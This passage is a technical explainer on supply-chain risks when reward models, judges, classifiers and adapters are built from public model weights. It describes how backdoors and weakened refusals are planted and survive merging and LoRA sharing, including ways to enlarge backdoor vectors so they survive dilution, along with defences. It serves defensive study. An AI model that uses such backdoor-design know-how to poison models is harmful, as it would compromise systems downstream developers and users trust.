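# Supply chain risks in alignment components built from public model weights

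## What are alignment components, and what defects can they inherit from public weights?

An alignment component is a model, or part of a model, that developers use to make an AI system behave as they intend. Examples include reward models, which score answers during training; judges, which grade answers; safety classifiers, which flag harmful text; and the checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) from which a developer starts training an assistant. Developers often build these components from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family relations of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository.

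Building alignment components from public weights saves a great deal of money, but it also puts the results of a stranger's training run inside a system that people need to trust. An inherited defect is an unwanted property of a published model that persists in something a developer makes from it. Whether a defect persists depends largely on what it is and on how the model is modified between the download and the finished product.

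### The parts

A language model consists of a fixed procedure and a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model has had only the first and longest round of training, next-token prediction on a huge body of text, and it tends to continue text rather than answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to Florida's governor and internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from that base, replied in two sentences.

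Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and the saved result is a fine-tuned checkpoint. When the examples pair instructions with good responses, people call the result an instruction-tuned or "instruct" model.

Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. With a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the developer freezes those weights and trains pairs of thin matrices. The product of each pair is added to one of the model's matrices as a correction. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, under 1% as many, so adapters are small enough to share like plug-ins.

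Merging combines the parameters of several fine-tuned models into one, with no further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why the models normally need a common base. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so two models fine-tuned from the same base still use the same internal units for roughly the same jobs, and a blend of the two still works. The units of unrelated networks do not correspond in this way. Many merging methods operate on task vectors. A task vector is a model's fine-tuned weights minus its base weights.

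Distillation copies a teacher model's behaviour without copying its weights, by training a student model on the teacher's outputs. In sequence distillation, the student trains only on text the teacher generated. In logit distillation, it learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, which gives it much more information per token.

The policy is the language model that answers users and that the developer is aligning. A reward model scores answers, and training pushes the policy toward high-scoring ones. Teams usually make a reward model by fine-tuning an instruction-tuned language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked. A judge is a language model that a developer prompts or trains to grade other models' answers, often by writing out a verdict. The two categories overlap, and Lambert treats judges as a kind of reward model.

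### One assistant, many publishers

A hypothetical five-person team wants to build an assistant for a chain of pharmacies. They cannot afford to train a base model, so they start from an 8-billion-parameter instruct model published by a large company. On an account they do not recognise, they find an adapter described as making refusals firmer on questions about dangerous doses. They attach it, like the results, and fold it into the model's weights. The assistant also needs Spanish, so they merge in a Spanish fine-tune of the same base from another uploader.

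By now the assistant's file contains the work of three publishers, and the team has not trained anything. The true number may well be higher, because a merge partner carries changes from every model it descends from. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of a single IBM model, Granite 3.1, across five generations.

To improve the answers, the team next downloads a reward model. A public reward model can itself be built from a series of other public models. For example, *AdaJudge* (2026) describes URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which was built from the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which was built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Skywork's model is a likely choice for a team like this one because Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that its second version was one of the two most-downloaded dedicated reward models in their pool of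 27. The newer series in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also starts from other companies' weights, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen3.

Intermediate models in such a chain can pass on their own properties. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models trained from Tülu 3 8B with others trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both starting models descend from the same Llama base, but the abilities each gained in later training appeared to carry over into the reward models. There is no obvious reason why defects would not carry over too.

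None of the reward model's weights enter the assistant, but its preferences do. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write down the idealised outcome of this kind of training, which real runs approximate. For a given prompt,

new(y) ∝ start(y) × exp(β · r(y))

where y is a possible answer, start(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its score from the reward model, and β sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose two answers begin equally likely and the reward model scores one of them 2 points higher. With β = 1, that answer ends up e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. For the pharmacy team, strangers supplied both the starting probabilities and the scores.

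The last component is a public judge. The team saves a dozen checkpoints during training, has the judge grade sample answers from each, and ships the checkpoint with the best grades. The product doesn't contain the judge's weights, but a judge that grades oddly selects a different assistant. If the team later distils the assistant into a smaller model for phones, the assistant becomes a teacher, and its outputs may pass on some of the traits it acquired during development.

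### Four kinds of defect

A triggered backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions such as the capital of Peru correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of its training examples, a short phrase comes before the question and the target answer agrees with the user's guess. After training, the model answers Lima to a user who suggests Quito, unless the prompt opens with the phrase, in which case it answers Quito.

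The trigger can be a long template, a topic or a switch of language as well as a phrase. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who report these examples from the literature in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a trigger as a class of conditions. In the pharmacy assistant, any mention of back pain might trigger a recommendation for one maker's tablets. In a reward model, the hidden behaviour would be giving an undeserved score.

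A skew in values or scores that needs no trigger is always present. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Llama, by having them score single words as answers to prompts such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement ("success", "skills") relatively higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships ("love", "friends") relatively higher. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data, and their top answers were "Freedom" and "Love", respectively. The pretrained language models that the reward models were built on already showed the same leaning.

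A preference for freedom over love is debatable as a defect, but it did not come from the preference data. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report a less debatable defect in leading reward models, which avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favoured stereotypes about gender and profession. The two tendencies cancelled out, so an averaged bias score was near zero.

A model with weakened refusals answers harmful requests that it would previously have refused. Li and colleagues use a broader term, safety alignment drift, which also covers the opposite error of refusing harmless requests. In their tests, fine-tuning on entirely benign examples could alone compromise the safety training of instruct models. Some developers also remove safeguards deliberately. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of open-weight text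 models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Many have words like "uncensored" in their names, so people who download them know what they are getting, but people who download a merge may not know that it contains one of these models.

Malicious code in a model's files can do harm independently of the model's answers. Some file formats can hold instructions that run when a program opens the file. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) points to Pickle, a format that the PyTorch library uses to save models, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that a repository can include code that runs at load time. The pharmacy team could lose control of its machines before it had seen any answers. Formats that store only weights prevent most of these attacks, and a derived model that the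 team saves in such a format would normally not contain the code. These formats don't remove backdoors, skews or weak refusals, which are in the weights themselves.

Malicious code requires an attacker, and so does a backdoor in the usual sense, where someone has paired a trigger with a target behaviour. Skewed values and weakened refusals can arise by accident, but an attacker can also produce either on purpose. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from cyber agencies in eight countries issued in March 2026, lists both tampering that adds bias and tampering that adds a backdoor.

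But the attacker may not be the publisher. According to Li and colleagues, the most common assumption in the literature is that the attacker slips bad examples into the training data and never touches the weights. An honest publisher who trained on that data would unknowingly pass on the backdoor. The categories can also overlap, since some attacks both plant a backdoor and weaken refusals generally.

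### Why this differs from a software dependency

After decades of relying on strangers' work, programmers have a routine for dealing with a bad open-source library, but only some of it transfers to models. Someone reads the code, or the changes since the last version. Everyone else checks their software inventory for the library's name and version number, then installs the repaired release.

Weights can't be read the way code can. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) contrasts traditional applications, which keep sensitive information in specific memory locations, with neural networks, which spread knowledge over countless weighted connections. No line in the pharmacy assistant's file contains the instruction to recommend one maker's tablets. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks security risks in software, calls models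 "binary black boxes" and says static inspection (examining a program without running it) offers little assurance. An analyst can now sometimes find a trigger in the weights, as the title of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* states, but this falls far short of reviewing a model line by line.

Inventories can also miss inherited defects, because security tools commonly identify a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Changing one number in the file gives a completely different hash, so fine-tuning, folding in an adapter, merging and quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save memory) each produce a file with a new hash. If somebody discovers a backdoor in the Spanish fine-tune and the repository blocks that file, the pharmacy assistant won't match anything on the blocklist. NCSC New Zealand also cautions that hash checks only verify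 a file against its source, so a model that was bad when its publisher uploaded it will pass.

A program normally declares its libraries in a machine-readable list, but models often do not declare their parents. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face did. It also found that over half had no model card, the page of documentation that accompanies a model. A few months later, Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67%. The two studies may have used different snapshots or different definitions of a card. On either figure, hundreds of thousands of models have no documentation. OWASP also points out that a card does not guarantee anything about a model's origin.

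The comparison with software is least useful for repairs. A program usually keeps its library separate, so replacing the library is enough. A fine-tuned or merged model contains an altered copy of its parent's weights, so fixing the parent doesn't fix the copy. Public weights are also hard to withdraw. Casper and colleagues recall that OpenAI could revert an update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluation found it excessively sycophantic, but nobody can reliably stop people from using weights they have already downloaded. An adapter kept in its own file is most like an ordinary software dependency because a team can detach it. The pharmacy team lost that option when it merged its adapter into the model.

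### Attack success rate and harmful compliance rate

Much of the evidence on inheritance uses one of two percentages. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. The harmful compliance rate is the share of untriggered harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

Suppose the pharmacy team has two candidate merge partners. It sends each model 200 harmful requests, once as written and once with a particular phrase added at the start, and counts how many the model answers.

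| | Requests as written | Same requests after the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 of 200 (3%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Model B | 46 of 200 (23%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |

Model A has a harmful compliance rate of 3% and, for this phrase, an attack success rate of 95%. Model B has weak refusals but no sign of a backdoor, because the phrase changes the count by only two requests. Without the untriggered figure, B's 24% could easily be mistaken for evidence of a successful attack. *ToxScreen* (2026), a work on detecting poisoned models, reports the rate both with and without the trigger. In practice, the team has a worse problem. It does not know the phrase, so it sees only the first column of results, where A looks much safer than B.

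Attack success rate also applies to other hidden behaviours, but the definition of success depends on the behaviour. In the capital-city example, it is the share of triggered questions on which the model endorses the user's wrong suggestion. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports a rate near 1.00 for a working backdoor. The paper also tracks clean accuracy, the share of untriggered questions the model answers correctly. A stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at about 0.88 in this case, because an owner would notice a drop.

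At this scale, another model usually classifies each response as compliant or not. *ToxScreen* uses a yes/no classifier from the HarmBench test suite, alongside a search for stock refusal phrases. A different classifier could give a different compliance rate for the same responses, so small differences between papers' rates mean little. The HarmBench classifier is itself an alignment component built from public weights, since it is a version of Llama 2 13B.

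## Does a backdoor survive when its carrier is merged with other models?

If the Spanish fine-tune in the pharmacy team's assistant contains a backdoor, whether the assistant inherits it depends largely on whether the attacker planned for a merge. An ordinary backdoor tends to fade as clean models make up more of the mix, and in 2024 one group proposed merging as a way to clean suspicious models with few resources. A backdoor designed for merging usually survives, with attack success rates above 90% in several experiments. Researchers have also built models that behave safely on their own and become dangerous only when merged.

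### The arithmetic of a merge

Most merging methods are variations on one formula:

merged = base + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂ + … + cₙτₙ

Here "base" means the weights of the shared base model, τ₁ is the first model's task vector (its fine-tuned weights minus the base weights), and the coefficient c₁ sets how much of that vector is added. Whoever merges the models chooses the coefficients. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) lists two common choices. Simple averaging gives each of n models a coefficient of 1/n, while task arithmetic typically gives every model 0.3, however many there are. Adding another clean model therefore reduces every other model's contribution under averaging, but not under a fixed 0.3. More complex methods discard some entries of each task vector before adding, or use different coefficients in different layers.

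A backdoor fits into this formula as one more vector. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, take a backdoored model and a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, and subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones. The difference, b, is the backdoor vector. The carrier (the model with the backdoor in it) then has a task vector with two parts, and its coefficient multiplies both:

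c · τ(carrier) = c · τ(clean) + c · b

If the coefficient is 1/3, a third of the backdoor vector b reaches the merged model. The pharmacy team can't shrink b alone, because it has no clean version of the Spanish model to subtract to isolate b. Pawlak and colleagues had both clean and backdoored versions of their models, so they could isolate it. When they added increasing amounts of b to a clean image classifier, the attack success rate rose steeply while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Subtracting b from a backdoored model weakened the attack.

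Losing two thirds of the vector doesn't mean losing two thirds of the behaviour. Take an invented model that gives whichever of two answers has the higher score, the normal one or the attacker's. When the trigger is present, let the attacker's answer lead by

margin = −4 + 10s

where s is the share of the backdoor vector left after merging. The −4 is a clean model's preference for the normal answer. In the carrier itself s = 1, the margin is 6, and the backdoor works. Averaging the carrier with two clean models gives s = 1/3 and a margin of −0.67, so the normal answer wins and the backdoor appears to have gone. But if the team likes the carrier's Spanish and gives it a weight of 2/3, the margin is 2.67 and the backdoor is back. The switch happens at s = 0.4. A half-and-half merge like the pharmacy team's would have a margin of 1, enough for the backdoor to work.

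In this example, a third of the backdoor remains in the weights even though the tests don't detect it, and merging the same models in different proportions could reactivate it. An attacker can also plan for dilution by making the backdoor vector twice as large, so that a one-third share gives the same 2.67 as two thirds of the original.

The example assumes that the clean partners don't push for or against the attacker's answer, which seems roughly right for typical partners. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of −0.01 between backdoor vectors and clean task vectors, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. So clean models mostly dilute a backdoor rather than cancel it. Real networks also don't respond linearly to weight changes. Pawlak and colleagues say that adding vectors works as expected when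 the model is large and has had a lot of pretraining, but they tested this only on image models.

### Merging as a cleaning method

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) make the case for merging as a repair in *Here's a Free Lunch*. They trained classifiers to label film reviews as positive or negative, starting from BERT, a small early language model. They planted a different backdoor in each of five copies by corrupting 20% of the training examples, so that the copy would label any review containing its trigger as "negative". Then they averaged the weights of backdoored and clean copies and measured how often the triggers still worked.

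Merging a backdoored model with one clean model weakened the backdoor considerably but was rarely enough to remove it. The success rate fell from 100% to 59.3% for a backdoor triggered by rare words, and from 100% to 34.7% for one triggered by an inserted sentence. Averaging all five backdoored models with one clean model lowered these rates to 12.7% and 3.9%. That is close to the clean model's own rates of 8.6% and 3.8% on the same inputs, which arise because it sometimes mislabels a review as "negative". The clean model's rate is therefore a useful baseline for judging such results. The most persistent of the five backdoors still scored 47.5% after the full merge, only slightly above the clean model's 41.4%.

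Surprisingly, the clean model was hardly necessary. Averaging the five backdoored models with one another gave attack success rates of 17.3% and 4.0%. Each backdoor had its own trigger, so the other four models diluted it. Arora and colleagues report an average drop in attack success of about 75% across their experiments, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The method also worked on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, where the rare-word backdoor's success rate fell to 7.0% and 5.0%. It needs no training data or knowledge of the trigger, so the same idea appears later as a repair for backdoored judges.

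In the same work, the outcome also depended on the partner. When the single clean partner had learned from IMDB film reviews instead of the carrier's own dataset, the rare-word backdoor's attack success rate stayed at 99.5%. A partner trained on Amazon product reviews brought it down to 78.0%. The carrier's share was one half in both merges, as in the one that gave 59.3%, so the share alone doesn't predict the result. Three such partners together cut the rate to 13.1%. Training time also mattered. When a carrier trained for nine passes over its data was merged with a clean model trained for three, the attack success rate was 67.3%. Longer training usually moves the weights further from the base, which would make the carrier's vectors larger relative to its partner's.

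Merging a suspicious model with a single clean one therefore isn't a reliable way to remove a backdoor. The evidence is decent for merging it with four or five models that do the same job, but only if the attacker didn't plan for merging. None of the five attacks in these experiments was designed to survive it.

### Backdoors that persist in image models

*BadMerging* shows the same weakness in existing backdoors, but also that an attacker can overcome it. Zhang, Chi and their co-workers merged image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Existing backdoors succeeded less than 20% of the time after a merge because the coefficients shrank them too much. The researchers then designed a backdoor to work whether its coefficient was small or large, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time with only one backdoored model in the merge.

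The backdoor could also affect a task that the attacker's model wasn't built for. In one scenario, the attacker supplies a model for recognising everyday objects and animals, and somebody merges it with a clean traffic-sign model that the attacker never modified. When the trigger is added to an image of a 120 km/h speed limit sign, the merged model classifies it as a stop sign.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, saw both effects when they merged six image classifiers, two of them backdoored. With the most accurate merging method they tried, attack success stayed above 70% on the two affected tasks and rose on tasks whose own models were clean. They attribute the spread to overlap between models fine-tuned from the same base, because a backdoor in weights that several tasks use affects all of those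 tasks. Their defence looks for weights that react strongly to small artificial disturbances of the image and resets them to the base model's values. It lowered attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 1%, a modest gain when the starting point is 70%.

The backdoor in that experiment targeted a type of image model and wasn't designed for merging, so preparation for merging can't fully explain why backdoors survive. Pawlak and colleagues found another part of the explanation. Some attackers choose a trigger first and train the model to respond to it. Others search for an image patch that already confuses the public base model and build the backdoor around that patch. Patches of the second kind worked on the base model before anyone had planted a backdoor, and they still worked in merges made entirely of clean models.

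This changes how to interpret the image results, because *BadMerging* uses triggers of the second kind. When Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, an ordinary backdoor with a fixed patch dropped to 0.2% on one dataset and 0.3% on another, while the *BadMerging* backdoor kept 27% and 84%. Some of what remained comes from a flaw in the base model, which the merged model would have had even without the attacker's contribution. Adding clean models can't dilute that flaw because they all descend from the same base.

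Pawlak and colleagues also used subtraction as a defence. They made their own backdoor vector from a plain white square and subtracted it from the merge, hoping it would resemble the unknown one. This cut the attack's success rate from 84% to about 67%, but made practically no difference against a stronger attack of their own, which had reached nearly 100%. Their work leaves open whether language models have flaws of this sort that survive every merge.

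### The same test on a language model

*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest comparison of ordinary and merge-ready backdoors in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately for three small classification tasks: whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a tweet is hateful. Only the first model had a backdoor, which made it output one fixed word whenever the trigger appeared. They then merged the three models in equal shares. The table gives attack success rates, shown as a range where they differed across the three tasks.

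| | Before merging | Task arithmetic | Model Breadcrumbs | DARE | DELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor designed for merging | 100% | 100% | 91.8–92.6% | 94.0–94.6% | 95.4–96.8% |

The last three columns show methods that discard part of each task vector before adding the rest. The designed backdoor survived all three, losing less than ten points.

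The difference between the two rows accounts for most of the apparent conflict in the literature. Arora and colleagues tested backdoors like the one in the first row and saw them fade. The backdoor in the second row survived, as the arithmetic suggests for a backdoor vector large enough to still work after losing some of its length. It worked just as well on the two tasks whose models were clean, and its success rate stayed at 100% as the number of merged tasks rose from two to six. The rate fell when the carrier's share became very small, but it was still high at a share of 0.2.

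Yuan and colleagues show the drawback of size with a cruder attack called LoBAM. When scaled up far enough, LoBAM also reached 100% after merging, but the model it produced scored 0% on its own advertised task beforehand, so nobody who tried that model would have merged it. Yuan and colleagues' own backdoor did much less damage. The merged model scored 74.4% on the sentence-matching task, against 77.8% for a merge with no attack, and lost about a point or less on the other two tasks. They also tried *BadMerging*'s method on Llama, and it failed even before the merge, so its success on image classifiers was weak evidence that it would work on language models.

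The experiment is narrow, however, because the backdoor only had to produce a single fixed word, which is about the easiest hidden behaviour there is, and the main tests used short classification prompts with 500 training examples per task. *RogueMerge* repeated the comparison on something closer to real use. It merged versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual questions and medical questions, and the backdoor had to produce a particular web address in reply to a triggered prompt. After merging, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, as before, but this time *Merge Hijacking*'s did too. *RogueMerge*'s own backdoor, whose training simulated a range of possible merges, still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time across four merging methods.

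*RogueMerge* attributes the failures to the way language models generate text one token at a time. A classifier has to get only one label right, whereas a model writing a web address has to get every token right, and a mistake changes the context for everything after it. If, for example, merging leaves the model with a 90% chance of producing each correct token, it will write a ten-token address correctly about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

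Two papers still report 100% and 0% for what is nominally the same attack. The harder task probably accounts for much of the gap. Some of it may come from who ran the test, since researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, and Yuan and colleagues do report success on mathematics and programming in a smaller set of trials. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with the attack in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*. They adapted *Merge Hijacking* to make a Llama model answer harmful requests, and it succeeded 48% of the time before merging and between 5% and 47% afterwards. They had altered the attack to make it less visible, so this isn't a straight replication either. The figures of 92% to 100% are best treated as results for fixed outputs on simple tasks. The broader claim that a backdoor can be made to survive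 merging in a language model doesn't depend on them, because *RogueMerge* supports it on harder tasks.

The backdoor also seems to survive when the attacker guesses wrong about the details. *RogueMerge* covered more than 170 merged models. On another model family, Qwen 2.5, the backdoor succeeded 73% of the time on prompts like those the attacker had trained on and 89% of the time on other prompts. When the clean partners came from a further-trained version of Llama rather than the one the attacker had used, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 84.3%.

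The same tests included a defect with no trigger, a general tendency to comply with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Switching to the further-trained Llama did not weaken this defect. Jailbreaks succeeded 69.8% of the time before the switch and 71.5% after. *RogueMerge* attributes the difference to precision. An exact response to an exact trigger depends on a small set of finely adjusted weights that interference from other models can easily disrupt, whereas a broad tendency doesn't need any one weight to be exactly right. Merged models can also lose refusals without an attacker, which a later section covers.

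One defence in *RogueMerge* follows from the formula. If a backdoor survives by being large, the person merging can cap the length of every task vector before adding it. The results depended on the cap. *RogueMerge* measured usefulness as the merged model's average score relative to the base model's, so 100% means no better than the base.

| | Backdoor success | Usefulness relative to base |
|---|---|---|
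| Clean merge, no cap | 0% | 123% |
| Backdoored merge, no cap | 99.3% | 132% |
| Backdoored merge, medium cap | 40.5% | 123% |
| Backdoored merge, strict cap | 0% | 112% |

*RogueMerge* calls this trade-off prohibitive, which seems too strong. The strict cap removed the backdoor and still left a model 12% better than the base. A team that doubted one of its sources might accept that. The cap is less effective against the other defects, since jailbreaks still succeeded 29.5% of the time under the strict setting. An attacker who expected a cap could also prepare for it.

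### Defects that appear only after merging

So far the carrier has been defective from the start, so a good enough test of the Spanish model would have found something. If a defect appears only when somebody combines the models, testing each model separately won't find it.

In April 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of models like this in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*. They aimed for a merged model that answers harmful requests without a trigger. They altered two fine-tuned models in each of three families, then sent 520 harmful requests to the original models, the altered models and the merges of both kinds of pair. The table shows the share of requests that drew harmful responses.

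| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two original models, separately | 3.1%, 8.1% | 1.0%, 1.9% | 25.0%, 21.9% |
| Original models merged | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Two altered models, separately | 26.3%, 29.0% | 23.3%, 3.1% | 23.1%, 26.2% |
| Altered models merged | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

The merged model stops refusing because merging adds weight changes together. Each of the two altered models contains part of a change that switches off refusals only when both parts are combined. Merges of unaltered models were about as safe as the models they combined, so ordinary merging did not cause the effect.

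The Mistral results are the most worrying. Each altered model answered about as many harmful requests as the originals, so safety tests of the separate models would have found nothing unusual, yet the merged model answered 85.4%. The Llama results don't fully support the claim that every source model stayed safe. The first Llama 2 model went from answering 3.1% of harmful requests to 26.3% before any merge, and anyone who compared it with the original would have noticed. The alterations also made the models worse at other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the two Mistral models dropped from 64.1% to 48.1% and 49.7%, which would make a downloader who ran a routine benchmark suspicious.

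The attack also depends on someone choosing both altered models and merging them in fairly similar proportions. For Mistral, a 60:40 split still gave 84.8%, but a 90:10 split gave 46.9%. Scaling the combined changes to 0.4 of full strength left the Llama 3 merge at 20.0%. Where Li, Zhang and their co-workers don't state the merging settings, they searched for the ones that produced the most harm, so the headline figures are closer to a worst case than to what an average user would get.

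The paper also tests a defence that uses safety data to choose the merging coefficients. This defence gave nearly all the weight to one model and nearly none to the other. The paper counts this as a failure because the merge was not balanced. For someone who wants a safe assistant, it looks more like a partial success, since the two models were barely combined.

It is hard for an attacker to control both models in a merge. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier attack, MergeBackdoor (2025), also required control of every model in the merge. Their own attack, from October 2026, requires control of only one. The attacker publishes a model that refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. Once somebody merges it with other models from the same base, the trigger starts to work.

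The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3.5 9B, with 120 harmful requests that were not used in training. In all three families, the altered model on its own answered none of the requests, even with the trigger. After it was merged with one or two clean models by three different methods, the merged models answered between 86% and 96% of triggered requests. Without the trigger, the Qwen merges still refused everything, the Gemma merges answered at most 4.2%, and the Llama merges answered up to 17.5%, compared with 2.5% for comparable clean Llama merges. The main results count an answer as harmful if it lacks stock refusal phrases, a rough measure that can also count harmless nonsense.

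In the margin example, the clean partners only took up room, but here the shift they cause in the weights activates the backdoor. Chen and colleagues picture the safe settings of a model's weights as a region. Their altered model lies inside it, but so close to the edge that a merge pushes it out. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to leave a model there, so this defect should very rarely arise by accident. One might conclude from Arora and colleagues that merging a model with clean ones helps remove a backdoor, but merging this model with clean ones activates it.

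Public repositories mostly scan uploads one at a time, before anyone has merged them. Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. They tested BEAT, a detector that tries to pick out triggered requests from the way they change a model's responses. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered request as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 50% is guessing. BEAT scored only 50% to 57% on the altered models before merging, because the trigger had no effect on them and there was no change in behaviour to detect. On the merged models, it scored between 94% and 100%. The pharmacy team would have had to run it on the finished assistant, rather than on the Spanish fine-tune, to learn anything useful.

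## What can a shared adapter carry into the models it is attached to?

An adapter can carry a working backdoor along with the skill that people download it for. In one 2026 study, 25 bad training examples made a small safety filter pass every attack that began with a certain phrase, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 96%. Adding a second adapter, or moving the first one to a related model, weakens a backdoor by widely varying amounts. Folding the adapter into the base model leaves the backdoor intact and makes it harder to inspect.

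### How a few megabytes can hold a hidden behaviour

A LoRA adapter's pair of thin matrices, B and A, turns a matrix W of the base model into

W + BA

usually with a fixed scaling factor on BA. In the rank-16 example from the first section, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, which gives the 131,072 numbers counted there. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, put an adapter for Llama 2 7B at about 10 megabytes and the full model at 14 gigabytes.

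A hidden behaviour needs very little of that space. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, and an input x produces

Wx + b(a · x)

The number a · x measures how strongly the input shows one pattern, and the adapter adds b in proportion to that number. Suppose a · x is 0 for most questions to the pharmacy assistant and 10 for questions that mention back pain. If the normal answer usually leads the attacker's by 4 points, and each unit of a · x shifts the score one point toward the attacker's answer, then the attacker's answer wins by 6 on back pain and nothing changes where a · x is 0. Together, a and b contain 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. They can be this small because the base model already represents back pain and can recommend a product, so the adapter only has to connect the two.

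Real adapters are more complicated than the rank-1 example, but experiments have found hidden behaviour concentrated in part of the network. Liu and colleagues deleted the part of a mathematics adapter that modifies the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The hidden behaviour's success rate fell from 92.5% to 35%, and the adapter remained as good at mathematics as before. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, replaced some feed-forward outputs in a backdoored model with those of a clean one, and the backdoor's success rate on triggered inputs fell from 73% to 3%. However, Lelle found no sign that the backdoor occupied one dominant direction in the weights, as the hidden behaviour does in the rank-1 example.

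### Stacking, moving and folding

A developer who attaches two adapters side by side gets W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Nothing here shrinks either update, whereas averaging three full models cuts each one's contribution to a third. Liu and colleagues used another method, which adds the thin matrices before multiplying them:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two products combine halves of adapters that nobody trained together, which may disturb both adapters.

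Researchers planted a backdoor in a mathematics adapter and, separately, in a coding adapter, both for Llama 2 7B. The backdoor made the model mention Amazon when a user asked about OpenAI. They also attached each backdoored adapter, unchanged, to Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained further from the same base. The table shows how often the hidden behaviour appeared.

| Backdoored adapter | Alone | With the other adapter, clean | Moved to Llama 2 Chat |
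|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.5% | 80% | 60% |
| Coding | 85% | 55% | 15% |

These tests are small. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 questions, so the drop from 92.5% to 80% would be a difference of five answers. The larger drops are harder to attribute to chance.

In the last column, the hidden behaviour transferred about as well as the useful skill did. The backdoored mathematics adapter raised Llama 2 Chat's score on a mathematics test from 28.4% to 30.4%, but the coding adapter lowered the model's programming score from 13.8% to 10.6%. Two adapters are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern is general, users will tend to keep the adapters whose hidden behaviour transfers, because those are also the ones that work on their model.

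Merging an adapter into a model means adding its weight change, BA, to the base weights, W, and saving the result. The model's answers stay the same, apart from rounding, but there is no longer a separate adapter file to examine. Anyone with the exact base model could still recover BA by subtraction if nothing else had changed, so Lelle slightly overstates the problem in treating the weight change as unrecoverable. The pharmacy team also merged in a Spanish model, so subtraction would give them a mixture of the adapter's changes and the Spanish model's.

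Merging full models seems to weaken these backdoors more. *LoBAM* (Yin et al., 2025) found that a backdoor trained with LoRA loses much of its effect in such a merge unless the attacker amplifies it. Adapters can also be harmful in combination, like the paired models in the previous section. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models, catalogues an attack called Colluding LoRA that merges adapters to break the safety training of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

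### One backdoor in many useful adapters

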